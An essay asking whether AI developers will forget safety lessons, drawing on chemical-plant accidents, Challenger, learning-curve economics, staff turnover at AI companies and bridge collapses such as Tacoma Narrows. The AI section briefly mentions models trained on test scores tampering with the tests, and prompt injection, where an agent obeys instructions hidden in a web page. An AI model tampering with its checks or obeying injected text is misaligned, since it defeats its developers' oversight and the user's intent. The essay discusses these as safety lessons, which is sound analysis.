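# Will AI developers forget their safety lessons? Evidence from bridges, aviation software and web security

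## What it means for a profession to forget a safety lesson

Engineers have learned much of what they know about safety from failures. When a bridge falls or a plant burns, investigators work out why, and people build the next one differently. A safety lesson is a finding about how a kind of system fails and what prevents that failure. Professions keep these lessons in written rules, tools, courses and the memories of experienced staff, and sometimes lose them.

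AI developers have learned most of their safety lessons within about a decade, and many of the people who learned them first-hand are still at work. But newcomers are joining the field quickly, and AI systems now do some of the development work. Will the safety knowledge of today's AI developers survive the arrival of people who did not take part in learning it? We can't yet tell from AI's own history, because its early cohorts (groups of people who entered the field in the same few years and learned it under the same conditions) have not retired. Older fields have been through this turnover several times. They include bridge design, where some historians have seen a major failure about every thirty years, and more recently aviation software and web security.

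### Kletz: organisations have no memory

Trevor Kletz worked for 38 years at the British chemical company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), where he ended his time as a safety adviser (Human Factors 101, *Remembering Trevor Kletz*). He wrote a monthly newsletter about accidents. In the November 1976 issue, *Some Accidents Which Have Recurred After Ten or More Years* (Kletz, 1976) paired old accidents with similar later ones.

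One pair of accidents began in 1928 at the company's Billingham factory, where workmen were modifying a 36-inch gas main. A closed valve separated the main from a gas-holder, but nobody knew that the valve leaked. One of the men struck a match to see what he was doing, and the explosion killed a man. The investigators concluded that fitters should not rely on a valve alone but should also insert a slip-plate, a solid disc that blocks the pipe. In 1967 a fitter took the cover off a large pump whose suction valve someone had left open. Oil hot enough to ignite by itself came out and caught fire. The pump had no slip-plates because fitting them was no longer the custom. Nobody remembered the 1928 accident until Kletz came across the report in the files.

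By 1983 Kletz had summed up the problem: "Organisations have no memory. Only people have memories", and after a while the people move on (quoted in Macleod, 2020, *Stories to keep us safe*). His book *Lessons from Disaster* (Kletz, 1993) is based on this idea. In a passage reprinted in *Learning Lessons from Accidents* (Mellin and Bond), he argued that industrial accidents happen because people do not use knowledge that is already available, and that organisations forget because individuals learn and then leave. In *Accidents of the Next 15 Years* (Kletz, 2008), he wrote that many of the accidents in his old newsletters were still recurring.

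The slip-plate case is good evidence that accidents recur, but weaker evidence about why. Kletz wrote that no one knew when or why the practice had lapsed. He suggested that "perhaps" the men who remembered 1928 had left, or that later plants had no room in the pipework for slip-plates. People can also forget without leaving. *How to Communicate Accidents*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that when the researcher Barry Throness interviewed employees of his own company about incidents in its safety database, their memories were almost completely gone after three years. People directly involved in an incident were among the few who still remembered it.

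### Rule, reason and skill

A safety lesson consists of a rule (fit a slip-plate), the reason for the rule (valves leak), and the practical skill of applying it, which includes recognizing when it is needed. A profession can forget one of these without forgetting the others.

In a second case from Kletz's newsletter, engineers remembered a safety recommendation for years but forgot the reason for it. In 1956 propylene leaked from a pump in an unventilated building, ignited at a furnace about 250 feet away and badly burned four men. ICI spent £300,000 on changes, including moving the pumps into an open-sided building where the air would disperse small leaks. Designers of new plants followed the recommendations for twelve years. Then, in 1968, they designed a compressor house with walls almost all the way round to shield a neighbouring workshop from the noise. They had forgotten why the earlier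 buildings were open. The compressor house was finished just as investigators reported on another explosion, of ethylene in a poorly ventilated space, which had killed four men. The company quickly pulled the walls down.

The designers of 1968 were responding to a genuine complaint about noise, not being careless. The people complaining could explain the problem, and nobody present could explain why the draught was needed. When people forget the reason for a rule, they tend to abandon the rule for the first competing concern that someone can explain. Kletz's newsletter therefore recommended a note beside every standard explaining why the company had adopted it.

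People who learn a rule without its reason also struggle to apply it to cases that its writers did not list. Kletz (2003), in *The Management of Organisational Change*, gives an example from the Esso gas plant at Longford, Australia, where an explosion killed two employees in 1998. A pump had stopped, and without its flow of warm oil a heat exchanger cooled to −48 °C. Steel that cold is brittle and can crack if it is warmed suddenly, so restarting the warm oil was dangerous. The operators did not know this. One of them had learned to close a certain valve when a temperature fell too low. In a test after his training, he gave the reason as "thermal damage" and was marked correct. At the inquiry he said he had no concept of what the phrase meant, so knowing the rule about the valve did not help him work out the danger to the heat exchanger.

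Skill is harder to see in written records. In the same article, Kletz describes the start-up of an ethylene plant at which a column overfilled with cold liquid for hours. The level instruments were disconnected or shut off. The column should have shown a level at 4 a.m., but nobody looked at it thoroughly until noon. The company had cut staff heavily in a recession some years before, so fewer experienced staff remained who knew to go outside and check when readings looked odd. Anyone who had gone outside would have seen ice on the column. A manager can write "go and look" in a procedure, but teaching people which readings are odd takes longer.

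### A test for repeated failures

Two accidents can look alike and still have different causes, so calling the later one "forgetting" needs evidence. Four questions help:

1. Was the lesson on record?
2. Did a workable remedy exist?
3. Did the people who repeated the mistake know the lesson and its reason?
4. Had those who knew it left, or had newcomers outnumbered them?

Suppose a hospital pharmacy gave a patient the wrong drug because two vials looked alike, then made a written rule to keep the two drugs on separate shelves. Years later the same mix-up happens. It is a forgotten lesson if a new pharmacist had put the shelves in alphabetical order without knowing why the drugs were kept apart. It is an overridden lesson if the manager knew the reason but put the drugs together anyway to avoid buying a second cabinet. It is a slip if the pharmacist knew the rule and meant to follow it, but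 put a vial back in the wrong place at the end of a night shift. An unsolved problem is a recorded danger with no known remedy, as when a few patients react badly to a drug and the pharmacy has recorded earlier reactions, but no test can tell in advance who will react. If nobody had recorded the danger before the accident, it is a discovery rather than a repeated mistake.

Safety regulators draw similar distinctions. HPOG's *Managing Human Failures*, which republishes text from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, separates unintended errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. *Human factors*, from Australia's offshore energy regulator NOPSEMA, also distinguishes slips from mistakes that people make because they lack experience or good information. These failures need different remedies. Checklists and review by a second person catch slips, and training helps people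 who lack knowledge, but these measures do little to stop a manager who knows the rule and breaks it because work is behind schedule.

A lesson can count as forgotten whether or not the people who knew it have left. The question about departures separates Kletz's mechanism, in which those people leave, from other reasons a lesson may not be known. Kletz wrote that the information from 1956 had not been lost before the 1969 ethylene explosion. Either it had failed to pass from one part of ICI to another, or the people who received it had not seen that a fire involving liquid propylene was relevant to a plant handling ethylene gas. This counts as a forgotten lesson, although it did not depend on anyone retiring.

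What people knew is usually the hardest thing to establish. *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood, Koutelos and colleagues, 2022) lists major accidents between 2013 and 2020, including those at a fertiliser plant in Texas and a chemical works in Tarragona, for which relevant lessons were already public and mostly written into standards. The paper treats these as failures to apply past lessons, which seems right. But its list does not establish whether staff on site had never heard of the lessons or had heard and carried on, and many confident statements about industrial forgetting also leave this unresolved.

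### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The main alternative explanation to forgetting is the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety norm because nothing has gone wrong so far. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven.

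Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that year that leaving the design alone was unacceptable, and recommended a redesign. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, inspectors found that gas had eroded a ring by 0.053 inches. The shuttle kept flying. By March 1984, NASA was accepting erosion within a limit instead of treating it as a sign that the design was wrong. It justified the next launch with a calculation that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and with a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed. In April 1985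 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, and launches continued.

The night before Challenger's last flight, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 °F. Their managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36 °F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted rising risk because they "got away with it last time", and quoted its member Richard Feynman, a physicist, who compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagrees. She went to the archives expecting to find misconduct and found people following their own procedures. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says that no one was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and repeated safe returns had convinced both engineers and managers that the shuttle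 was safe to fly. Her *System Effects* describes how a flight with a damaged ring, a warning sign, might be followed by one with little or no damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Later the damage came so often that it looked like normal operation.

Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and its history, but the Presidential Commission found that those who decided to launch were unaware of the recent history and of the engineers' continuing opposition. Both accounts can be true, because senior officials depended on summaries from lower levels. In early 1985, an 18-page analysis of the rings, which discussed cold weather, reached the top review as a single page that described the risk as acceptable and left out temperature.

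Judged by the four questions, Challenger was not a case of forgetting. NASA's own engineers had objected in writing that the joint violated accepted practice for O-rings and had proposed a remedy, and the people running the booster programme knew of the damage. "Overridden" is the closest verdict, although it suggests that someone considered the norm at a single moment and set it aside, whereas Vaughan's account describes hundreds of decisions that each looked reasonable.

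She also warns directly against the Kletz thesis. After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 in a similar way to Challenger, journalists concluded that NASA had never learned Challenger's lessons. Vaughan replies that NASA acted on most of what the Commission recommended, but that budget cuts and schedule pressure, much of it from the White House and Congress, then eroded the improvements. She argues that blaming fading memory overlooks these pressures. If she is right that they would have affected even people with perfect recall, better records alone would not have prevented the loss of Columbia.

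The two explanations overlap in how newcomers take up accepted practices. Vaughan notes that they may adopt a practice without questioning it, or may object at first and then give in when they learn that this is how things are done. They may never hear of a norm that their predecessors knowingly relaxed.

### What counts as a safety lesson in AI

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large collection of numbers that a computer uses to turn one text into another. Developers start with roughly random numbers. They have the model predict each next fragment of an enormous amount of text, and an automatic procedure shifts the numbers slightly towards values that would have made the prediction better. Later the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and similar adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because nobody writes the behaviour line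 by line, developers learn much about how the model behaves by testing it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. If a chatbot wrongly suggests deleting files, the user still has to delete them, but an agent may delete them itself.

A safety lesson in AI development has the same two parts as one in a chemical plant. If a program scores a model's code only by whether it passes certain tests, training can produce a model that tampers with the tests, so developers keep the tests out of its reach and check its work in other ways. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists what the field currently treats as safety work, including alignment (getting a model to behave as intended), red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults), filters that check for unsafe behaviour, and monitoring after release.

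Kroll and colleagues think the list is too narrow because most of it concerns the model and little of it concerns the company building the model, including its deadlines and incentives. They also agree more with Vaughan than with Kletz, because in the disasters they review, people knew about the hazards beforehand but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. However, they chose those disasters to illustrate organisational failings, so their review cannot show how often forgetting causes disasters.

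The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's concept to prompt injection, an attack in which a language model follows instructions in text it was only meant to process. For example, an agent summarising a web page might obey a sentence hidden in it. Willison (2025), recommending Rehberger's essay, wondered whether anyone would care about the problem while it had caused no headline-grabbing economic harm. No defence reliably stops prompt injection, but developers do know how to limit what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. A company that leaves those limits off because nothing bad has happened yet is reasoning as NASA did about the O-rings.

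## How knowledge is lost when staff leave and a field grows

Kletz argued from individual accidents that organisations forget because people leave. Economists have tried to measure the same loss in factories, where they can record what workers produce and how long it takes. A few researchers have since looked for it in accident records, which are more relevant here but much harder to interpret.

### Experience that wears out

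In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that each aeroplane needed less labour as a factory built more of them. Engineers came to expect the labour per plane to fall by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. If the tenth plane took 100,000 hours, the twentieth would take 80,000 and the fortieth 64,000. In this model, experience is the number of planes built so far, so it can only grow. A plane finished ten years ago by people who have since retired counts for as much as one finished last week.

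Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in a 1990 study of Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built during the Second World War. In their model a yard has a stock of experience, K, and some of it wears out every month:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + new output

Here λ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, no experience is lost and the model is the same as Wright's. If λ is below 1, past experience gradually stops improving present work, which is called knowledge depreciation. Each ship takes less labour as K rises, and more again if K shrinks.

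If a yard has 100 ships' worth of experience, λ is 0.96 and orders stop, it has 96 ships' worth left after one month, 92 after two and 61 after a year. Under steady production, K stops growing once the monthly loss, (1−λ)K, equals the monthly output. At λ = 0.96 that happens when K reaches 25 months' worth of output, so even a factory that has run at the same pace for thirty years has no more experience than that.

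The figure of 0.96 comes from *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard's 2000 article on the Lockheed L-1011 airliner. Lockheed gave him its labour records for all 250 planes, built between 1970 and 1984. The market was so unstable that yearly output ranged from 4 planes to 42. At first the labour hours per plane fell much as Wright would have predicted. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at the 181st plane, in March 1980.

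Wright's model can't explain a rise like that. When Benkard let experience depreciate, the model's total squared error fell from 12.9 to 2.9. He also allowed for the L-1011-500, a shorter version that Lockheed introduced in 1978. He estimated that the two versions shared only about 70% of their production tasks, though the same plants built them on the same line. His estimates imply that labour falls by 35–40% when experience doubles. Under that relationship, a year without production would raise the labour needed for the next plane by roughly 36–43%.

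Benkard explains the loss mostly by people changing jobs. When Lockheed laid workers off and later expanded, it often couldn't get the same people back. Its union contract also let senior workers "bump" junior ones out of their positions and called for filling vacancies from inside where possible, so one opening could lead as many as ten people to change jobs. Some workers were therefore still at Lockheed but no longer doing the work they knew. Benkard admits that "forgetting" may be the wrong word, since individual workers may not have forgotten anything. He can't separate the effects of fading skills and staff turnover in his data.

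Brachet and David used records of ambulance companies and their crews to separate the effects of turnover and skill decay. Turnover had twice the effect of skill decay. Among the productivity studies, this one most directly supports Kletz's mechanism, although it concerns how well crews did routine work, not whether they remembered a rare disaster.

### Disputed estimates

The shipyard estimates have not held up well. According to a passage by the researcher César Hidalgo, quoted in kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Argote and her colleagues found that yards lost 15–25% of their knowledge each month, which would leave 3–14% after a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to account for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to a more complicated ship will need more hours,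 and in a model that treats all ships alike, those extra hours will look like lost experience. Thompson's rates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero".

| Study | Monthly loss | Experience left after 12 months without production |
|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | 3–6% by Hidalgo's account, possibly zero | 48–69%, possibly all |
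| Benkard, L-1011 | 4% | 61% |

Economists have challenged the L-1011 result too. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a reanalysis by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on costs at McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, and knew that production could also be disrupted by parts shortages, strikes, and airlines with grounded planes demanding parts that had to be taken from unfinished ones. When the model included such disruptions, it closely tracked the cost of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without any organisational forgetting, and forgetting explained less of the L-1011 data.

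They also compared costs before and after strikes. Supervisors and managers kept the line going while assembly workers were away, and costs rose only slightly before returning to normal. This suggests that a factory can lose its workforce for a while without losing its knowledge. The evidence is weaker for permanent departures, because the strikers came back and the managers had never left. The L-1011 reanalysis is also limited because Lockheed's figures on parts shortages weren't available, so the economists had to use a substitute measure.

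Forgetting probably does happen in factories, but a rate of 4% or 20% a month can't be assumed to apply to other industries. These rates also describe productivity, and forgotten safety knowledge can take much longer to notice. A worker who has forgotten how to fit a door finds out the next morning, while someone who has forgotten why a valve needs a slip-plate may not find out for decades.

### Accidents in mines and rocket launches

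Peter Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) used US coal-mining records from 1983 to 2006 to test whether a mine that had suffered a fatal accident was less likely to suffer another. The sample contained 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents, according to his university, BYU. For two years after a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85% lower. The effect then gradually faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident cut the risk of a fatal one by only 7%, and for only a year.

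Madsen suggested turnover as a reason the protection weakened, but this was his opinion, since his data could not show why or how mines learned. About 37% of employees in the industry left their jobs each year, taking their memory of the accident with them. If departures were spread evenly, 40% of a mine's workers would still be there after two years and 10% after five. The five-year figure fits his finding. The two-year figure fits less well, because more than half of the witnesses would have left before the protection started to weaken. Perhaps the remaining 40% were enough to keep everyone else careful, or inspectors and managers paid extra attention at first and later stopped.

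Research on rocket launches is more encouraging about how long lessons last. Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates held, half of the knowledge from a failure would be lost in about six years, and half of the knowledge from a success in about eight months.

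University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes Desai's comparison of two shuttle flights. A piece of insulation came off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and little investigation followed. A few months later, another piece came off during the launch of Columbia, and that shuttle was lost with its crew. NASA then halted flights, and a major investigation recommended 29 changes. People treated only the second incident as something to learn from, although the physical warning had been much the same both times.

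*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017), however, raises a serious statistical objection to the launch study. It examines the usual method in this research, which predicts whether an attempt will fail from the numbers of earlier successes and failures, and names Madsen and Desai's paper as an example. Bennett and Snyder tested the method on simulated organisations that learn nothing, generating 1,000 attempts that each had a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. In one such run, with six failures, the method wrongly reported a statistically significant effect in which each past failure reduced the chance of another by about three percentage points.

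The method goes wrong because of how it counts successes and failures. If the attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them, each group, except perhaps the last, is a string of successes ending in one failure. Within a group, failure always comes when the count of successes is highest, so the method estimates that successes make failure more likely. But the real risk hasn't changed, so the method has to offset this false rise by estimating that each failure lowers the risk, which looks like learning. A flaw in how the method tests statistical significance makes false results even more common. In the invented data, significant results appeared about half the time instead of the expected 5%.

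Bennett and Snyder then tried a better method on liver transplants, looking at how one operation's outcome affected the next few. They found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failure, and in some versions of the analysis a failure made another one more likely. They didn't rerun the launch data, and they note that extra controls can weaken the false pattern, so Madsen and Desai may still be right, but the 89% figure is too uncertain to rely on. *Driven to Distraction*, a paper on failures caused by human error, describes the evidence on whether organisations learn from failure as inconclusive and even conflicting.

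Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, suggest that organisations alternate between learning lessons and forgetting them. They developed the idea from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on drug companies. According to UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons. Afterwards these companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. They became less cautious as time passed without another error.

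The three researchers use "forgetting" to mean a change in what a company concentrates on. They list staff turnover as a cause, but also complacency, reorganisation, investors and new executives. Managers could remember the withdrawn drug well and still decide, five uneventful years later, that patents matter more. That would be an overridden lesson by the four questions in the previous section. The drug study therefore supports Vaughan at least as much as Kletz, and the coal study doesn't show which of them is right.

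### How many people were there?

None of these studies gives a rate of forgetting that we can apply to AI. But we can work out how many of an organisation's staff were present when it learned a particular lesson.

Suppose an organisation has N employees when an accident happens. Each year a fraction a of the staff leaves, and hiring more than replaces them, so that the headcount grows by a fraction g. After t years, N(1−a)^t of the original employees remain. The total headcount is N(1+g)^t. Dividing one by the other gives the share of staff who remember the accident at first hand:

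share = ((1−a)/(1+g))^t

The formula assumes that the rates are constant, that nobody who leaves comes back, and that veterans and newcomers are equally likely to leave. In most workplaces newcomers are more likely to leave, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

Two examples with illustrative rates show how growth and departures reduce the share of original staff. In a settled profession that grows by 2% a year while 5% of its members leave, a group of 1,000 engineers becomes about 1,811 after 30 years, and 215 of them, or 12%, are original members. A young company that starts with 100 people, doubles every year and loses 15% of its staff annually has 400 people after two years, of whom 72, or 18%, were there at the start. After two and a half years that share is down to 12%, the same as in the settled profession after 30 years.

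The two groups reached 12% in very different ways. In the profession, almost four-fifths of the people who saw the accident have left, whereas in the company two-thirds remain but are heavily outnumbered. A newcomer to the company who wonders why a rule exists can still ask one of them. Growth by itself doesn't destroy a lesson, but it means people make most decisions without anyone present who remembers it.

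Suppose 12% of a company's staff remember the accident. If the company picks five people at random to review a design, the chance that at least one of them remembers it is 1 − 0.88^5, or about 47%. With ten reviewers, the chance rises to 72%. A sensible company would instead make sure that a veteran attended the important reviews, which is easy enough while most of the veterans still work there but much harder after thirty years.

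### AI companies

The young company in the example resembles OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in its years of fastest growth. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to more than 1,700 by September 2024, when the New York Times reported that 80% of them had joined since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. So about 20% of the staff had been there 21 months earlier. The formula gives 22% for the same period if 15% of staff leave and the headcount doubles each year.

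SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of new employees at Anthropic were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures correspond to yearly losses of 11% to 20%, so the illustrative 15% is reasonable.

The most useful count of safety researchers is by Stephen McAleese, who estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. That is growth of 26% a year. If 15% left the field each year, which is a guess, about 31% of the 2025 researchers would have been there in 2022. Safety researchers are therefore a more experienced group than the staff of a company that doubles every year, but many of the newcomers at such a company will not be working with them.

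None of these figures measures what staff knew, and some are much weaker than others. The OpenAI headcounts are fairly solid, but they are old and include salespeople and lawyers, who may have joined more recently than the people who train models. SignalFire tracks careers from outside the companies and measures whether new hires stay, which may differ from whether veterans stay. McAleese had to estimate staff numbers for many organisations, and the safety teams inside large companies are especially hard to count.

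Headcounts also don't show what happens when a company breaks up a team. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. That October it also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. Other members moved to different parts of OpenAI. In the formula they still count as people who remember, but we can't tell from the reorganisations alone whether they stopped doing the work they knew, like Lockheed's bumped workers, or taught their new colleagues things that a separate safety team never would have.

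### Knowledge without witnesses

Leike joined Anthropic in the same month and continued working on alignment, so the profession kept the knowledge that OpenAI lost. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, so a good deal of experience has moved between these two companies instead of disappearing. High turnover is much less worrying when people leave for a competitor than when they retire.

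Staff who move to another company probably can't take all of their knowledge with them. Benkard found that only about 70% of production experience carried over between two versions of one aeroplane, and he expected less to carry over between different aeroplanes. AI companies use similar methods, which should help, but a researcher who knows exactly how one company's training system tends to fail will have to relearn some of that elsewhere.

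A car factory provides the best evidence that knowledge can also outlast the people who discovered it. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied an assembly plant that made nearly 200,000 cars a year. Defects fell quickly after production began, halving with each tenfold increase in the number of cars built. The plant later added a second shift, which began with fewer defects than the first shift had, as Picker (2012) explains in *Learning by Doing*. We would expect it to have begun with as many if the knowledge had existed only in the heads of the first shift. Absences made little difference to quality, and the operations that went wrong most often on one shift tended to go wrong on the other too, even with different workers. Most of what the workers had learned was now in the plant's equipment and procedures.

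The second shift would count as 0% in the first-hand-memory formula, yet it did better than the pioneers. But managers at the plant measured defects constantly, so they could see whether a fix had worked and notice if it stopped working. Safety work often lacks this feedback. When a rule prevents a rare disaster, people can't see it working, and they usually see no difference if they stop following it.

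The coal mines learned far less from other mines' accidents than from their own. Madsen found that a fatal accident made another at the same mine about 85% less likely, but reduced the risk at other American mines by only 2.5–3%, according to BYU. The smaller effect may still have saved more lives because it applied to so many mines. If 1,000 other mines each became 2.5% safer, the combined benefit would equal removing all the risk from 25 mines, compared with 85% of the risk at the one mine that had the accident. The effect on other mines also grew stronger after three or four years, just as the risk at the mine that had the accident was returning to its old level. BYU attributes this later improvement to tighter regulation, which applied even to miners who had no memory of the accident.

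AI developers will increasingly depend on such second-hand lessons, however many staff they retain. In any company that doubles in size every year, most employees are newcomers, and the headcount excludes the AI agents that now write code alongside them. A company could keep its share of veterans high by hiring few beginners, but it would then have fewer people to take over when the veterans left.

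## Bridges: design rules used after their reasons were forgotten

Few bridge designers ever see one of their own bridges fall, so for well over a century they have learned about collapse from teachers, books and design rules. In 1977 Paul Sibly and his supervisor at University College London, Alastair Walker, published a study of how engineers forget such lessons. *The 30 year failure cycle* (Brady, 2013) reports that they examined 143 accidents and found a pattern in a few famous ones. Engineers had built a type of bridge successfully for years, and then one fell because of a weakness they had not considered.

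### Five collapses

In the 1840s, British railway engineers made long bridges by joining cast-iron girders end to end and adding wrought-iron ties, which they thought of as a reserve of strength. The Dee Bridge had the longest span of this kind, at nearly 100 feet. But the ties squeezed and bent the girders, which buckled sideways in 1847. A government inspector had passed the bridge the year before. According to a historian quoted by the engineer Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004), the inspector disliked the design but approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

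One night in December 1879, the wind blew the highest girders of the Tay Bridge in Scotland into the river, along with a train and 75 passengers. Thomas Bouch had designed the bridge for barely a fifth of the wind force it may have met that night. The Quebec Bridge, with an 1,800-foot main span, was to be the longest cantilever bridge in the world. In 1907, during construction, the parts in compression buckled, and 75 of the 86 workers on the bridge died. In 1940 the wind shook the light, narrow deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State until it broke up.

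In the fifth case, two bridges built with steel box girders, which are hollow beams made of welded plates, collapsed in 1970. The plates buckled because of slight irregularities in them and stresses left by the welding. The collapse at Milford Haven in Wales killed four people, and that of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne killed 35.

Sibly and Walker concluded that these engineers had made their bridges as strong as the accepted methods required. The bridges fell because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

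### How a sound method goes wrong

In Sibly and Walker's explanation, engineers develop a design method that ignores a factor that hardly matters in small structures, and for years the method produces good bridges. Its inventors know roughly where it stops being valid, but engineers who learn it later mostly know that it works. Meanwhile, clients want longer, lighter and cheaper spans, and at some size the ignored factor determines whether the bridge stands. A designer can then do every calculation correctly and still have a bridge fail because he has, in their words, "simply extended the design method once too often".

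A beam's own weight is an example of a factor that grows with size. Suppose that holding itself up takes 4% of the strength of a 30-foot beam, and engineers get used to ignoring it. If they double every dimension, the beam weighs eight times as much but its cross-section is only four times as large, so its own weight takes 8% of its strength. At 240 feet it takes 32%, and at 750 feet the beam can't hold itself up. In an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006), Petroski notes that Galileo told of large ships and obelisks that broke after their builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller ones.

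Real bridge designers do allow for a beam's weight. The factors behind the five collapses were harder to see, and more arithmetic would not have revealed them. In *Failed Bridges* (2010), Joachim Scheer found hardly any collapse that more detailed calculation would have prevented, because the designers had usually left some possibility out of their calculations.

The bridge designers Sibly and Walker describe kept following a rule but forgot where it stopped applying, whereas the designers of the compressor house Kletz describes dropped a rule because they had forgotten the reason for it. The bridge designers' mistake is harder for a colleague to catch because everyone involved is following accepted practice.

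The five cases don't fit this explanation equally well. The design of the Dee girders rested on a misconception that many leading engineers of the day shared, so there may have been nothing to forget. None of the Tay Bridge's spans was longer than engineers were used to, and the president of the court of inquiry called the bridge badly designed, badly built and badly maintained. At Quebec, a royal commission found a disorganised project whose chief consulting engineer never visited the site. Firth's *Learning from history* describes steel box girders as a relatively new technology in 1970, so engineers had had little time to forget how they worked. Tacoma Narrows is the clearest case of forgetting, because engineers had known about the danger, and how to prevent it, for most of a century.

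### Tacoma Narrows

Wind had been wrecking suspension bridges since at least 1818. Many British engineers responded by turning to other kinds of bridge, but John Roebling, the American who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied the wrecks. According to NASA (2013), he concluded that wind was the greatest danger to suspension bridges. He therefore made the decks heavy so that wind could not easily move them, stiffened them with trusses so that they bent less, and ran diagonal cables, called stays, to the deck to limit any movement that did start.

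These measures worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about the problem. Sibly and Walker wrote that by the 1900s, a failure caused by the wind's effect on a moving deck seemed very remote and probably didn't enter designers' thinking. Petroski writes in American Scientist that twentieth-century designers considered Roebling's stays redundant and left them out. This is understandable, because a deck that never sways looks the same whether or not the stays are holding it still.

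Designers also made bridges lighter to follow fashion and save money. In an interview with HistoryNet, Petroski said that by the 1930s engineers thought the Brooklyn Bridge looked clunky. They admired the George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931, and wanted to build bridges that looked like ribbons of steel. Many new bridges were in remote places, where two narrow lanes were enough for the traffic, so designers made them narrower as well as shallower.

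At Tacoma, the designer Leon Moisseiff had to span more than half a mile. Relative to its span, his deck was about as shallow as the George Washington Bridge's, but much narrower and lighter. The span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the New York bridge, and each foot of deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds, compared with 31,000 pounds in New York. The George Washington Bridge's shallow deck had been safe because it was so heavy and wide. Moisseiff copied its shallowness but not its weight or width, and by then designers had also stopped using the stays and trusses.

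Sibly and Walker list earlier warning signs on other bridges, from small undulations on the Golden Gate Bridge to "potentially destructive oscillations" on the Thousand Islands Bridge, between New York State and Ontario. By the late 1930s engineers were adding cables to several bridges to steady them. They couldn't agree whether the cables should run from the foot of each tower up to the main cables or from the top of each tower down to the deck. The second arrangement was close to Roebling's stays, so they were partly rediscovering what he had known in the 1850s.

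The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in a 42-mile-per-hour wind on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. Investigators found that the design had followed the accepted practice of the day, so a reviewer who checked it against that practice would have passed it. The replacement bridge had stiffening trusses.

The profession as a whole seems to have forgotten the lesson, since accepted practice no longer took account of the danger from wind. The danger was on record and a workable remedy existed, but Roebling's generation was long gone. It is less clear what Moisseiff himself knew. Brady leaves open whether he was unaware of the warnings from other bridges or went ahead despite them. Petroski told HistoryNet that some engineers had called the design too slender and that Moisseiff "pulled rank" on them. If they had explained the danger from wind, he overrode the lesson. If they only felt that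 the bridge looked too thin, they may have kept Roebling's caution without his reasons, and would have found it hard to win an argument with the leading expert.

According to Petroski, Moisseiff had worked on the design of every major American suspension bridge since the Brooklyn Bridge. This does not fit well with the idea that lessons disappear when inexperienced people take over. His decades of experience were with bridges that had stayed up, and that experience gave him the authority to dismiss people who were worried.

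### Is there a thirty-year cycle?

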